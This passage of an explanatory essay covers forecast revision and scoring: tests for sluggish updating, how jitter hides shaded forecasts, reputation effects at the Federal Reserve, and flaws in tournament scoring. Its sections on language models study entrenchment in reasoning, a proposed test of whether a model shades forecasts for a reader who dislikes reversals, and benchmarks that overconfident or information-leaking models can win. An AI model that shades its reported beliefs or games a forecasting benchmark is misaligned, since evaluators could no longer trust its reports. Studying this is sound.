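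He also has to average over many questions. Bob's total movement from January to April is 0.005, while his uncertainty has gone up by about 0.046. Taken alone, this looks like too much movement, although Bob actually moves too little. Anyone's forecast would look this way after moving towards 50%. The comparison makes sense only if it includes the questions on which the news supported Bob's forecast, with every outcome added at the end.

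No single path of forecasts can show that a forecaster moves too little, though one can sometimes show that she moves too much. In a 2019 draft, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69. As an example of a path with very little movement, they describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. Every day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, so if he never makes one, an honest forecaster may go from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, with a total movement close to zero.

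Sluggish updating takes a lot of data to detect. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who gave each new piece of evidence 85% of its proper weight. Their test detected the sluggishness in 13% of samples of ten questions and 63% of samples of 100 questions. Checking whether each change in a forecast predicted the next detected it in only 14% of the 100-question samples.

### How to pass the test dishonestly

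Augenblick and Rabin show that random errors in recorded beliefs add to the measured movement. If the errors are independent and have variance σ², each step gains 2σ² on average, because the reports at both ends of the step contain errors. They treat this as a measurement problem, which is small for errors of ordinary size. But a forecaster who knows about the test could
 add random errors deliberately to hide sluggish updating.

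The forecaster who says 65% when she believes 80% has a shortfall in movement of 0.045. Suppose she flips a coin and adds or subtracts 15 points, reporting either 80% or 50%, and does the same around 35% after bad news. This jitter has a variance of 0.0225 and adds twice that, 0.045, to her movement, which exactly cancels the shortfall.

The table compares her with an honest forecaster and with one who says 50% until the question resolves. The average movement at resolution is also the expected Brier score at the middle date.

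| Report after the news | Movement after the news | Movement at resolution (Brier score) | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 80% or 20% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Shaded: 65% or 35% | 0.0225 | 0.1825 | 0.205 |
| Shaded, with jitter | 0.045 | 0.205 | 0.25 |
| Unchanged: 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the forecaster who shades fails the test, and she is the most accurate of the three who hide something. She can pass by adding jitter, but her expected Brier score at the middle date is then 0.205, compared with 0.16 for honest reports. She still looks steadier than an honest forecaster, with half the movement after the news. An employer who disciplines people for failing the test would encourage them to add noise or stop updating.

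A cleverer statistical test wouldn't catch the jittering forecaster, because an honest forecaster who happened to miss the news on half of her questions would produce the same record. The jittering forecaster reports 80% or 20%, correctly, half the time and 50% the rest of the time. Her 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time and her 50% forecasts half the time, so she also passes the calibration check.

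Augenblick and Rabin point out that people who miss or ignore a signal still satisfy their equation. They consider this reasonable, since a rational person can fail to hear something. But an employer can't use the test to distinguish someone who didn't hear the news from someone who pretended not to. For the same reason, the stubborn forecaster Christiano worried about most, who repeats 75% until he can no longer defend it, may pass more easily than one who changes his forecast in small steps.

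The forecaster can't hide the loss of accuracy from someone who can compare her forecast with a better one. If twenty colleagues heard the same news and moved to 80%, her 50% stands out immediately, and over many questions her Brier score will be worse than theirs.

### Do policymakers shade their forecasts?

Tillmann (2011), in *Reputation and Forecast Revisions*, looked for Bob's behaviour in the forecasts of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. The paper uses the forecasts that individual members submitted between 1992 and 2000, which the Federal Reserve released after a ten-year delay. Each July, members forecast inflation, growth and unemployment for the end of the following year, then revised their forecasts in February and again the next July.

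Tillmann checked whether a member's latest revision predicted the error left in the forecast. If members who raise a forecast usually end up too high, they are revising too much, and if they usually end up too low, too little. A rational member's own revision shouldn't predict the error.

In February, members revised their forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment too much. In July, they revised their growth forecasts too little. Only the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks and members without a vote that year did the same for inflation, and there was no clear pattern for unemployment. Tillmann thinks members were building reputations, because a bold early change suggests special insight, and small later changes make a forecaster look experienced and nearly right already. This resembles the sequence in a model by the economists Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole.

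Inattention could also make forecasts sluggish. Tillmann finds this implausible because the Federal Reserve puts vast resources into preparing each meeting. A stronger argument is that he had individual forecasts, and someone who seldom looks at the data, but revises fully when she does, makes errors that her own last revision can't predict.

An average hides the difference between forecasters who shade their updates and forecasters who haven't noticed the news. Suppose ten forecasters are at 75% when news arrives that justifies 50%. Each month, half of those who haven't yet noticed the news do so and go straight to 50%. The average falls to about 63%, then 56%, then 53%, as it could if each forecaster were shading. An evaluator should therefore never use a consensus forecast to judge whether the individual forecasters are sluggish.

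Honest error is harder to rule out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Economic data are a weak guide to the end of the year in February and a better one by July. Committee members who made this ordinary mistake could therefore produce Tillmann's pattern even if they cared nothing for their reputations.

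The case for reputation therefore depends on who smoothed their forecasts and when. In July, the members most prone to revise too little were those without a vote, who may have had fewer other ways to impress their colleagues. But all the nonvoters were regional bank presidents, who may differ from the governors in Washington in other ways. The February results are also mixed, because voting members overdid their revisions to growth forecasts more than nonvoters did.

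A change in disclosure rules comes closer to an experiment. From 1994 the Federal Reserve published a short reason for each policy change, and released transcripts of its meetings after five years. This changed the members' audience, but there is no obvious reason why it would have changed their skill at reading economic data. Their July revisions to inflation and growth forecasts then became too small, as we would expect if members were worried about their reputations. However, individual forecasts were still secret, so any effect on them was indirect, and the July result for unemployment went the other way. The data also contain at most two July meetings from before the change, so one unusual year could account for much of the difference. The evidence suggests that reputation mattered, but is weak on how much.

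Other studies of professional forecasters have the same difficulty. Tillmann cites Peterson (2001), who found the same sequence of bold first revisions and timid second ones among professional interest rate forecasters. Kirchgässner and Müller (2006) found that German economic forecasters smooth their revisions, and interpreted this as reluctance to admit mistakes. Clements, Joutz and Stekler (2007) found smoothing in the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts but not in their forecasts of real variables such as output. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2011) derived the same regression from a theory of inattention and used its slope to estimate how often people update their information. The same result can therefore be read as a measure of embarrassment or of inattention. The rating agencies are an easier case only because they announce that they avoid reversals.

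### Forecasters with less reason to look steady

A forecasting tournament gives some idea of how people update when they aren't penalised for changing their minds. The Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers to forecast geopolitical events from 2011 to 2015 in a competition sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed over 400,000 of the project's forecasts in *Small steps to accuracy*, concentrating on 515 people who had updated on at least ten questions. These people worked alone and couldn't see each other's forecasts. They received gift certificates for taking part and no money for accuracy, but a leaderboard showed the fifty with the best Brier scores. Each day's standing forecast counted towards the score, so leaving an outdated forecast in place worsened the score.

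The forecasters still didn't update much. On average, they made two forecasts per question, including the first, on questions that were typically open for almost three months. When they updated, they moved by an average of 20 points. About a fifth of all entries repeated the previous number.

Small updates and frequent updates were both associated with accuracy, but for different reasons. Forecasters who made small updates were more accurate from the start, so they had less to correct. Forecasters who frequently updated started out no more accurate than others but improved over time.

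Atanasov and colleagues tested whether people updated too little. They recalculated each series of forecasts as if every update had been up to 30% larger or smaller, then scored the last forecast. Making the updates 20–30% larger improved the average Brier score by only 0.3%. On average, then, these forecasters were hardly sluggish, at least in the size of the updates they chose to make.

Augenblick and Rabin applied their movement test to 3,408 forecasters and 291 events from the same project, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors could explain the excess only if they had a standard deviation of about 13 points for a forecaster at 50%, which seems too large. The excess also tended to persist in the same people. Among those who forecast more than average, it had a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second halves of the year.

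The two results seem to conflict, since one suggests that slightly larger updates would help and the other that people already move too much. Differences in the samples and measures may explain this, but a single bias could also produce both results. If people forget part of what they learned earlier, their forecasts would swing more with the latest news. Their last forecast would also be too timid, because they would be less certain than all the evidence justifies.

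Neither study can separate reputational concern from inattention or honest error, because both had only the reports. Atanasov and colleagues assume that reports are a reasonable proxy for beliefs, which is fair when people are competing on a proper score. The infrequent updates look like inattention, since volunteers have other things to do. The results are evidence against the idea that people naturally update too little. If office analysts update much more sluggishly than these volunteers on similar questions, the office is a likely cause. But an office differs from a tournament in its questions and workload, so this wouldn't prove that the analysts were protecting their reputations.

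### Language models

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) applied the martingale property to language models by testing whether a model's starting belief predicts how its belief will change. They plotted the change against the starting belief over many questions and took the slope of the best-fitting line as the score. A rational agent should score zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which they call entrenchment.

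Shading produces a positive score too. In the example above, the forecaster's 65% reports end at 80% on average and her 35% reports at 20%, which gives a score of 1 for the last step. With jitter she would score zero.

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models answered forecasting questions, debated contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. A second model read the written reasoning and estimated, step by step, the first model's apparent confidence in its answer. When a model reasoned alone, its score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions.

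The effect was small at each step. The average score for forecasting was 0.037, so two questions that started at 80% and 20% would drift apart by about 2 points per step. This drift can build up over a long chain of thought. The average was higher for paper decisions (0.086) and contested opinions (0.103). Telling the models to think critically hardly changed the overall average. Having a model debate a copy of itself may have done more, since none of the 18 debate scores on forecasting questions differed significantly from zero. In forecasting, setups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. The study found no such link for paper decisions.

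This differs from Bob's problem because the model mostly received no news while it reasoned. Its own reasoning strengthened its first impression. Some of the effect may also come from how models phrase their reasoning. The second model could judge only the wording, so a model that opens cautiously and states its conclusion firmly would score above zero even if its estimate never changed. The scores therefore describe reported beliefs and can't show whether a model held back something it had worked out. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a similar case, the sequence of answers that a model generates for itself, and uses it to define when the model's belief is stable enough to converge.

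*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of entrenchment when models did receive data. Five frontier models chose batches of simulated experiments, deciding, for example, which protein variants or reaction conditions to try next. After each batch, they received real measurements from published datasets. Another model read over 13,000 passages of their reasoning and estimated which options they thought best.

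Akke and colleagues first had to fix a flaw in both the Martingale Score and the movement test. If a noisy reading makes the starting belief look too high, the next reading will usually be lower, and the agent will seem to have reversed itself. They simulated a perfectly rational agent, added noise to its beliefs, and got a Martingale Score of −0.035. After their correction the score was close to zero. (Claude Opus 4.8 had spotted the bias while looking for bugs in their code, although the fix it proposed was incomplete.)

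After the correction, the models still overreacted to new data in every version of the task, most strongly after the first batch. The flaw also doesn't explain the earlier finding of entrenchment, because this kind of noise lowers the Martingale Score. Without it, the positive scores would probably have been higher.

The correction wouldn't catch the jittering forecaster. For the movement test, it estimates noise from how often one move reverses the last. Shading makes successive moves more likely to continue in the same direction, while jitter makes them more likely to reverse, and in her reports these effects cancel exactly.

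A third study, *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025), found that models react too little to news. It used 1,613 pairs of a question from the forecasting site Metaculus and a related news item. Small open models forecast each question with and without the news, and the study compared the change in their forecasts with the change in the site's crowd forecast. When the models gave their confidence as a number, the direction of their change (up, down or none) matched the crowd's at most 35% of the time. When they were asked only for the direction, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time. So some of the apparent failure to update was difficulty in expressing the update as a number.

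The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which was too coarse to show a change of 3 percentage points in their beliefs. The crowd may have been reacting to something other than the article that the researchers' search found. If the crowd overreacts, a model that updates correctly will look sluggish by comparison. The models also had at most 8 billion parameters and were far weaker than the ones that Akke and colleagues tested.

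The three studies used different models and tasks, so it is too early to say whether language models in general update too much or too little. An evaluator should test the model he plans to use, on the kind of evidence it will be given. He can also give two fresh copies of the model the same forecast history and the same news, and tell only one of them that its reader dislikes reversals, a test that would be nearly impossible with Bob. If that copy consistently changes its forecasts less over many questions, the difference comes from what it was told about the reader, since inattention and honest error should affect both copies equally. None of the three studies made this comparison.

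## How to score forecasts that change over time

Detecting slow updating in a forecaster's record takes a lot of data, and the forecaster can hide it by adding noise. Bob's employer might do better to use a score that penalizes lagging behind the evidence. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper, but that only makes honesty the best policy for one probability stated once. Bob states several probabilities before a question resolves, and his employer has to combine them into one score.

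If the employer scores only the January forecast, Bob has no scoring incentive to revise it, and if the employer scores only the last one, his earlier forecasts don't affect his score. A commenter on the reply to Christiano suggested treating Bob as if he repeated his latest forecast every day until he changed it, and scoring every day's forecast once the outcome is clear. In the commenter's example, Bob says 75% on 1 January and 60% on 1 February, and the question resolves on 1 March, which counts as 31 forecasts of 75% and 28 of 60%. Their logarithmic scores, where lower is better, are as follows.

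| Outcome | January | February | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 31 × 0.288 ≈ 8.92 | 28 × 0.511 ≈ 14.30 | 23.22 |
| It does not happen | 31 × 1.386 ≈ 42.98 | 28 × 0.916 ≈ 25.66 | 68.63 |

(The comment says that the event happened, but its formula uses the logarithms of 25% and 40%, so it fits the second row.)

On 1 February, Bob can no longer change his score for January's forecasts, which will add either 8.92 or 42.98 to his total. He can still affect his February score, which he expects to be lowest if he reports what he believes each day. If he believes 60% but keeps saying 75% to defend his January forecast, he adds about 0.054 a day to his expected score, or 1.5 over the month, without improving his January score.

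The Good Judgment Project already carried forecasts forward like this, and so does the public site Good Judgment Open. Another commenter liked the idea but pointed out that the score can go wrong if it isn't properly normalised for questions that run for different lengths of time.

### How averaging spoils a daily score

An employer who wants to compare scores on short and long questions may divide each total score by the number of days the question was open. This is harmless if the closing date is fixed, but harmful on a question like the tram forecaster's, which closes when the line opens, or at the end of the year if it hasn't opened by then.

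Suppose that "yes" would close a question on day 10 and "no" would close it on day 100, and that a forecaster believes 50%. Her first day makes up a tenth of her average if the answer is yes, but only a hundredth if it is no. Using the Brier score, she wants the report r that minimises

0.5 × (1 − r)²/10 + 0.5 × r²/100.

The probability is 10/11, or about 91%. If she learns nothing new, she should say 91% for all ten days. On day 11 she knows the answer is no and drops to 0%.

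| Report for the first ten days | Average if yes | Average if no | Expected average | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 2.50 |
| 91% | 0.008 | 0.083 | 0.045 | 4.17 |

Misreporting cuts her expected average by two-thirds. If the employer adds up the daily scores instead, honest forecasts again score best, because each day then counts equally whichever way the question resolves. Dividing that total by the planned length of 100 days works too.

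Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, showed that Good Judgment Open and several related sites had this flaw. In one example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question runs for a year. The opening forecast with the best expected score is 74%. In another, the event has a 1% chance of happening after one day, and otherwise the question runs for two years. They give the best forecast as 99.86%, but their own formula gives about 88%, which is still far above 1%.

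Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the problem with the US agency behind the original tournament, but the other participants voted not to fix it. The flaw may therefore explain some of the excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found in the tournament data, since a forecaster who starts far too high usually has to lower the forecast a lot, but it is hard to say how much. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, on which the crowd started suspiciously high. This is only one example, and they doubt that anyone inflated the early forecasts deliberately.

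One disadvantage of adding up the scores is that questions that close early are worth fewer points. This regularly confuses new users of Metaculus, which scores this way.

Impatience can also lead forecasters to misreport their beliefs. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top forecaster who expected many points if the US government soon sued one of three technology companies. A "no" would come only years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his score. If he valued late points half as much as early ones and thought a lawsuit was 50% likely, he would do best to report 67%. An employer can avoid this by waiting until the planned closing date to score every forecast, even when the answer comes early.

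### Prizes for coming first

Even a correct total can encourage misreporting if the employer uses it to pick a winner. Suppose a forecaster cares only about winning and has one rival, who reports 70%. She also believes 70%. If she reports that, they tie and she wins half the time. If she reports 71%, she beats her rival whenever the event happens, so she wins 70% of the time, although her expected Brier score is worse by 0.0001.

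In a contest with several forecasters, the best one can have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win.

People do respond to this incentive. The machine learning competition site Kaggle runs a yearly contest to forecast college basketball games. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the 2017 winner, who built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

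*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that this problem can persist in a different form even when there are many questions, although many organisers hope it will disappear. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that every event has a 90% chance of happening, while her rivals know nothing and say 50%. If she reports 90%, she beats them as long as more than 70% of the events happen. If she reports 70%, more than 60% is enough, so she gives up some accuracy for a better chance of winning.

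With 32 questions, she would win the prize about 99.9% of the time by forecasting honestly, so she gains very little by hedging. But if she cares only about the prize, she will hedge anyway, and the organiser will get forecasts that are 20 points off. Anyone reading her record would think she was slow to change her mind, although nobody had punished her for changing it. More reassuringly, Monroe and colleagues also found that two competitors will be roughly honest if each thinks they could win and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes.

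Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if it always picks the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes. They therefore propose a lottery. With n forecasters and one question, each forecaster wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others),

where a score is 1 minus the Brier score. Her chance of winning now rises and falls with her own proper score. Against the rival at 70%, honesty gives her a 50% chance and saying 71% gives her 49.995%. For a contest with many questions, the organiser holds a lottery on each one and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This keeps people honest provided that they regard the questions as unrelated. They can also revise their forecasts along the way, as long as the organiser draws the lotteries only after all the forecasts are in.

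The lottery makes winning depend heavily on luck. With 100 forecasters and one question, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance of winning. Frongillo and colleagues calculated how many questions are enough to make a good winner likely. For 100 forecasters, their formulas give a 95% chance of choosing someone within 0.1 of the best accuracy after about 1,500 questions if the top score wins and everyone is honest. For the lottery, they give about 440,000 questions. Both figures are upper limits on the number needed, but the lottery's requirement does grow much faster with the number of forecasters. The researchers also designed a different random method that needs far fewer questions than the lottery and keeps reports close to beliefs, though not identical.

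*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that no significant competition has used either method, partly because organisers dislike choosing winners at random. The paper's alternative scores each person's forecasts against the average forecast of the most accurate other forecasters, instead of against the outcome. In two past competitions, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, these scores predicted people's accuracy on other questions better than ordinary scores did.

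But they haven't proved that it makes people honest, and it could be risky where people update too slowly. If the best forecasters are all still at 75%, someone who has honestly moved to 50% will look wrong. An employer with a few analysts could more simply pay each according to their own score and not name a winner.

### Choosing what to forecast, and when

A forecaster can also improve her score by forecasting only the easy questions. Suppose her average Brier score is 0.16. A question with a true probability of 40% has an expected score of 0.24 even if she forecasts it perfectly, so answering it can be expected to make her average worse. Sempere and Lawsen show that she should skip every question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%. If she forecasts anything between 40% and 60%, her average will get worse whatever the outcome.

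Forecasters can also improve their scores by waiting. In *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, Lewis points out that anyone can get very close to a perfect Brier score by forecasting 0% the day before a question closes, if the event hasn't happened yet. A forecaster who makes a forecast in March and honestly revises it all year will look worse than someone who first forecasts in December.

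One correction is to compare each forecast with the crowd's on the same question and day, but forecasters can then choose questions where the crowd is weak. Lewis finds that political questions on Good Judgment Open attract less able forecasters than technical ones do, which makes the crowd easier to beat on them. A good forecaster may also lower her average lead by answering questions where the crowd is already nearly right. If the crowd's forecast is 5% and she knows the answer is no, she can gain only 0.0025.

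If a forecaster is scored on her total lead over the crowd, rather than her average lead, she has a reason to answer every question, including those she knows nothing about. On those she can copy the crowd's average forecast, which can't score worse than the crowd's members do on average, and scores better whenever they disagree. According to Sempere and Lawsen's paper, one of the two, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought that someone could reach its top 100 within months just by copying. People who copy forecasts on hundreds of questions seldom go back to update them, so the crowd's forecast becomes slower to respond to news.

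If everyone answers the same questions from the same day, most of these problems disappear. An employer can assign the questions, but a public site can't. Sempere and Lawsen suggest that a site could instead enter the crowd's median for anyone who hasn't answered. Copying the median then scores no better than not answering, and a forecaster who notices that the crowd is wrong has a reason to say so.

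Another problem with public rankings is that people fear for their place. Lewis expects this fear to slow learning, since people learn partly by making mistakes. A forecaster who cares about her rank also has reason to keep useful evidence to herself. Yet a single ranking may mean little. Lewis has ranked anywhere from the top 0.1% to well below average on different sets of questions, and he puts much of this variation down to luck. One of his best results came from a dozen questions on which he had typically said 20% and the crowd 40%, and none of the events happened.

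### Scoring calibration

Calibration checks help detect sluggish forecasts, but an employer who rewards calibration directly may reward forecasters who know very little. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster doesn't even need to know how often it rains. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in the 1990s that she can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events by watching her own record and choosing her forecasts partly at random.

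A well-informed forecaster can look worse on calibration than an uninformed one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and everyone else 0.5%, and one of the five becomes pope. Her 10% forecasts came true 20% of the time and her 0.5% forecasts never did, so her calibration is worse, although her Brier score is better (0.0085 compared with 0.0099).

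The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups forecasts of the same probability and averages the gaps between the stated probability and how often the events happened. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) describes events whose true probabilities vary between one-third and two-thirds. An honest forecaster who knows these probabilities exactly will almost never state the same number twice. Each of her groups contains one event, which either happened or didn't, so every gap is at least a third. Someone who says 50% every time has one large group and an error close to zero.

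They also prove that on all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing all of a forecaster's forecasts with their average never increases her error and often reduces it. Suppose she says 75%, 40% and 55% as news comes in. She could do at least as well by saying 57% throughout, so an employer who rewarded good scores on these measures would encourage her not to update her forecasts.

One solution is to divide the forecasts into two groups at a random cutoff. In each group, the evaluator adds up the signed differences between forecasts and outcomes and squares the total. He then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages over all possible cutoffs. The expected score is the forecaster's error relative to the true probabilities, plus a term for luck that her reports can't affect, so, as with the Brier score, she can't gain by misreporting.

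But this still doesn't measure how much she knows. Suppose 50 of 100 questions each have an 80% chance of a yes, and the other 50 a 20% chance. Someone who knows which are which expects an error of 0.0016. Someone who always says 50% expects the same error, because both people are calibrated and only the luck term is left. Their expected Brier scores do differ, at 0.16 for the first person and 0.25 for the second.

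This measure assumes that the forecaster makes all her forecasts before she sees any outcomes. If she sees outcomes as she goes along, she can use them to make her record look better calibrated. For example, if her 30% forecasts have come true less than 30% of the time, she can say 30% for something she thinks is likely. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) notes that forecasters can lower their calibration error by basing predictions on past outcomes in this way.

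*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) offers an approximate solution, which subtracts an allowance for chance from the error and sets any negative result to zero. An honest forecaster expects a result close to zero, so she has little to gain by cheating.

These guarantees are easy to lose. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) discusses a measure that uses whichever proper scoring rule makes the forecaster look worst. This measure doesn't reward honesty, even though each of the rules does. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) found that a measure that rewards honesty on yes-or-no questions stops doing so when an evaluator applies it to a model's confidence in its chosen answer without correcting it. Most employers would be safer rewarding the Brier or logarithmic score and using calibration only to diagnose problems.

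### Benchmarks for AI forecasters

Developers often compare AI forecasters on a fixed set of questions and adopt the one with the best score. Paleka and colleagues show that picking the top scorer can favour overconfident models, especially when many questions depend on the same event. For example, a model forecasting the politics of 2025 from September 2024 could assume that one candidate would win the presidential election and base every other answer on that. It would score very well if that candidate won and badly otherwise. A model that gave its honest probabilities would score moderately well either way.

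A hidden coin toss shows how an honest model can lose to one that gambles. If the hidden coin lands heads, every later flip has a two-thirds chance of heads; otherwise, every later flip has a one-third chance. One model always forecasts a 67% chance of heads, another always forecasts 33%, and the honest one forecasts 50%. The honest model's expected logarithmic score is 0.69 per flip, where lower is better. The expected score is 0.64 for the gambler that guessed the hidden coin correctly and 0.87 for the other. After enough flips, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly rank first.

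The honest model forecasts 50% for every flip because it has to make all its forecasts in advance. If it could update after each flip, it would soon work out how the hidden coin had landed. Its total score would then be at most 0.69 worse than the lucky gambler's, however many flips there were. A developer who looked only at the ranking would still choose the gambler, even though the two scores would hardly differ.

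If a developer tests a hundred models with different biases, the winner is likely to be one whose biases happened to suit that year's events, even if no model was deliberately gaming the benchmark. Paleka and colleagues think it unclear whether current models bet consistently on shared events, since their answers often contradict each other. They recommend testing models on several separate periods, with different starting dates, so that no single event decides the result.

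Models can also score well by using information they shouldn't have. Many benchmarks take their questions from forecasting sites, so a model may look up the crowd's forecast. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model that forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it.

In tests on past events, the choice of questions can also give away the answer. For example, a benchmark made in 2025 might include a question, written as if in 2021, about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have an answer by 2025 if that answer was no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and 10% in another had a similar problem.

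Search tools can also leak information about later events, even when results are restricted by date. When researchers searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to before 2020, they still got pages about American politics that had become relevant only after the Capitol riot in 2021. Such leaks can distort tests of whether a model updates correctly, because a model that effectively knows the outcome will seem to respond very well to early news.

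Even a proper score depends on the recorded answers being correct. If 2% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a model that is certain of an event gets its best expected score by reporting 98%. This matters especially for the logarithmic score, where a single wrong answer can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts.

### Does the score have to be the whole evaluation?

According to the reply to Christiano, a proper score leads someone like Bob to forecast honestly only if nothing else matters to him. This condition is stricter than necessary, since a fixed salary does no harm if it doesn't depend on what he forecasts. Rewards that do depend on his forecasts distort them roughly in proportion to how much those rewards matter to him compared with the score.

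Scoring forecasts every day can help if the employer is willing to pay more in total for accuracy. In the earlier illustration, Bob reported 70% when he believed 50%, because the movement penalty mattered four times as much as accuracy. Suppose he is penalized once, when he revises his forecast, but receives the full accuracy payment for each of February's 28 days. His best report then falls to 53%. If the employer instead splits the original payment across the 28 days, his best report is still 70%.

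Even when only the score counts, people can be led to misreport or stay silent if prizes depend on rank, scores are averaged over the days a question is open, or questions are optional. Each of these practices uses a proper score in a way that is no longer proper.

Bob's employer also can't control what other people think of him. Sempere and Lawsen note that reputation may be worth more to forecasters than anything a site pays them, and that people who forecast on several sites can choose which results to publicise. They suggest keeping the winners anonymous, although the site might then have to offer more money.

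There is also good reason to reward more than individual accuracy. One experienced forecaster, commenting on the reply, argued that people with mediocre calibration who share excellent evidence help a group more than excellent forecasters who explain nothing. A score based only on beating others discourages people from sharing evidence. A top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she now commented less, particularly in tournaments with cash prizes. Sempere and Lawsen propose paying each person partly for the accuracy of the group's forecast. This can keep people honest, but only if the score itself determines the payment. If it determines shares of a fixed prize, helping a colleague again reduces the helper's own share.

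The reply also suggests making Bob bet in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. Suppose Bob bought recession contracts at 75 cents in January. In February he believes the chance of a recession is 50%, and the price is 70 cents. He expects to lose 25 cents on each contract he keeps but only 5 cents on each one he sells, so he has a clear reason to act on his new belief, and he doesn't have to explain himself to anyone. Even someone who saw the sale couldn't be sure he had changed his mind, because he might have needed the money or wanted to reduce his risk.

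Markets work less well when fees are high or bets are small. *Inner and Outer Alignment Failures in current forecasting systems* gives the example of PredictIt, an American political betting site, where high fees and limits on bets can mean that correcting a wrong price isn't worth it. Traders may also be able to profit by misleading each other. Sempere and Lawsen describe a 2017 poll of doubtful origin that showed the singer Kid Rock ahead of a Michigan senator. The price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. The pollster denied trying to move the market, and an elections expert thought mischief was a more likely motive than money.

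A play-money market that rewards the richest traders has the same problem as any other contest for first place. Witkowski and colleagues point out that the organiser can avoid this by awarding one prize at random, with each trader's chance of winning proportional to their balance.

For AI systems, Paleka and colleagues recommend trading for profit on live markets as a final test. Information from the future can't leak into such a test, and copying the crowd earns nothing. But separating skill from luck takes a long time, and profits don't show whether a system updated by the right amount. Bob's sale at 70 cents likewise suggests that he thinks the probability of a recession is below 70%, but it doesn't show whether he believes 65% or 20%. To learn how Bob's beliefs change, his employer will still have to ask him for probabilities.

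## When to ask for a revision and what to show the forecaster first

Bob's employer may have no useful way to score him. If Bob answers one large question a year, his score will depend mostly on luck for a long time, and many advisers work on projects whose success nobody can define in a contract. These people work for their reputations, because clients judge an adviser's ability from how things turned out and pay accordingly next time. The employer can't control what clients admire, but he can decide when to ask for a forecast, how often to ask again, and what forecasters know about their colleagues' views when they answer.

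### Bold at first, cautious later

Concern for reputation can make people exaggerate a change of belief as well as hold it back. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), Prendergast and Stole modelled managers who invest using noisy information that arrives over time. Only the manager knows how precise his information is, and the market tries to infer this from how much he changes his investments. According to Li's summary in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change* (2007), managers exaggerate their early changes and later become too conservative.

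The way honest forecasters revise their forecasts explains this pattern. Suppose everyone starts with the same forecast of next year's economic growth, which is typically wrong by one percentage point, and each forecaster then gets a private reading every month. An able forecaster's readings are typically off by half a point and a weaker forecaster's by a whole point. If both are honest, the able one typically moves by 0.89 points after her first reading and 0.30 after her second, while the weaker one moves by 0.71 and then 0.41. A large first move and a small second one both suggest ability, so a forecaster who wants to look able has reason to exaggerate the first and understate the second.

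The first move is also safe for her reputation, because she is departing from the consensus and not from a forecast of her own. Later changes suggest that she was wrong before. An evaluator who suspects this sequence, as Tillmann did at the Federal Reserve, should read an early departure from the consensus as overstated and a later revision as understated. A single correction for sluggishness, like the one that recovered Bob's 50% from his 70%, would therefore be wrong for the early forecasts.

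### Why reputation blurs a forecast

The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen found a different problem when they studied forecasters who don't know how good their own information is. It arises because the forecaster and her audience share some public information. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2013) explains the problem without much mathematics.

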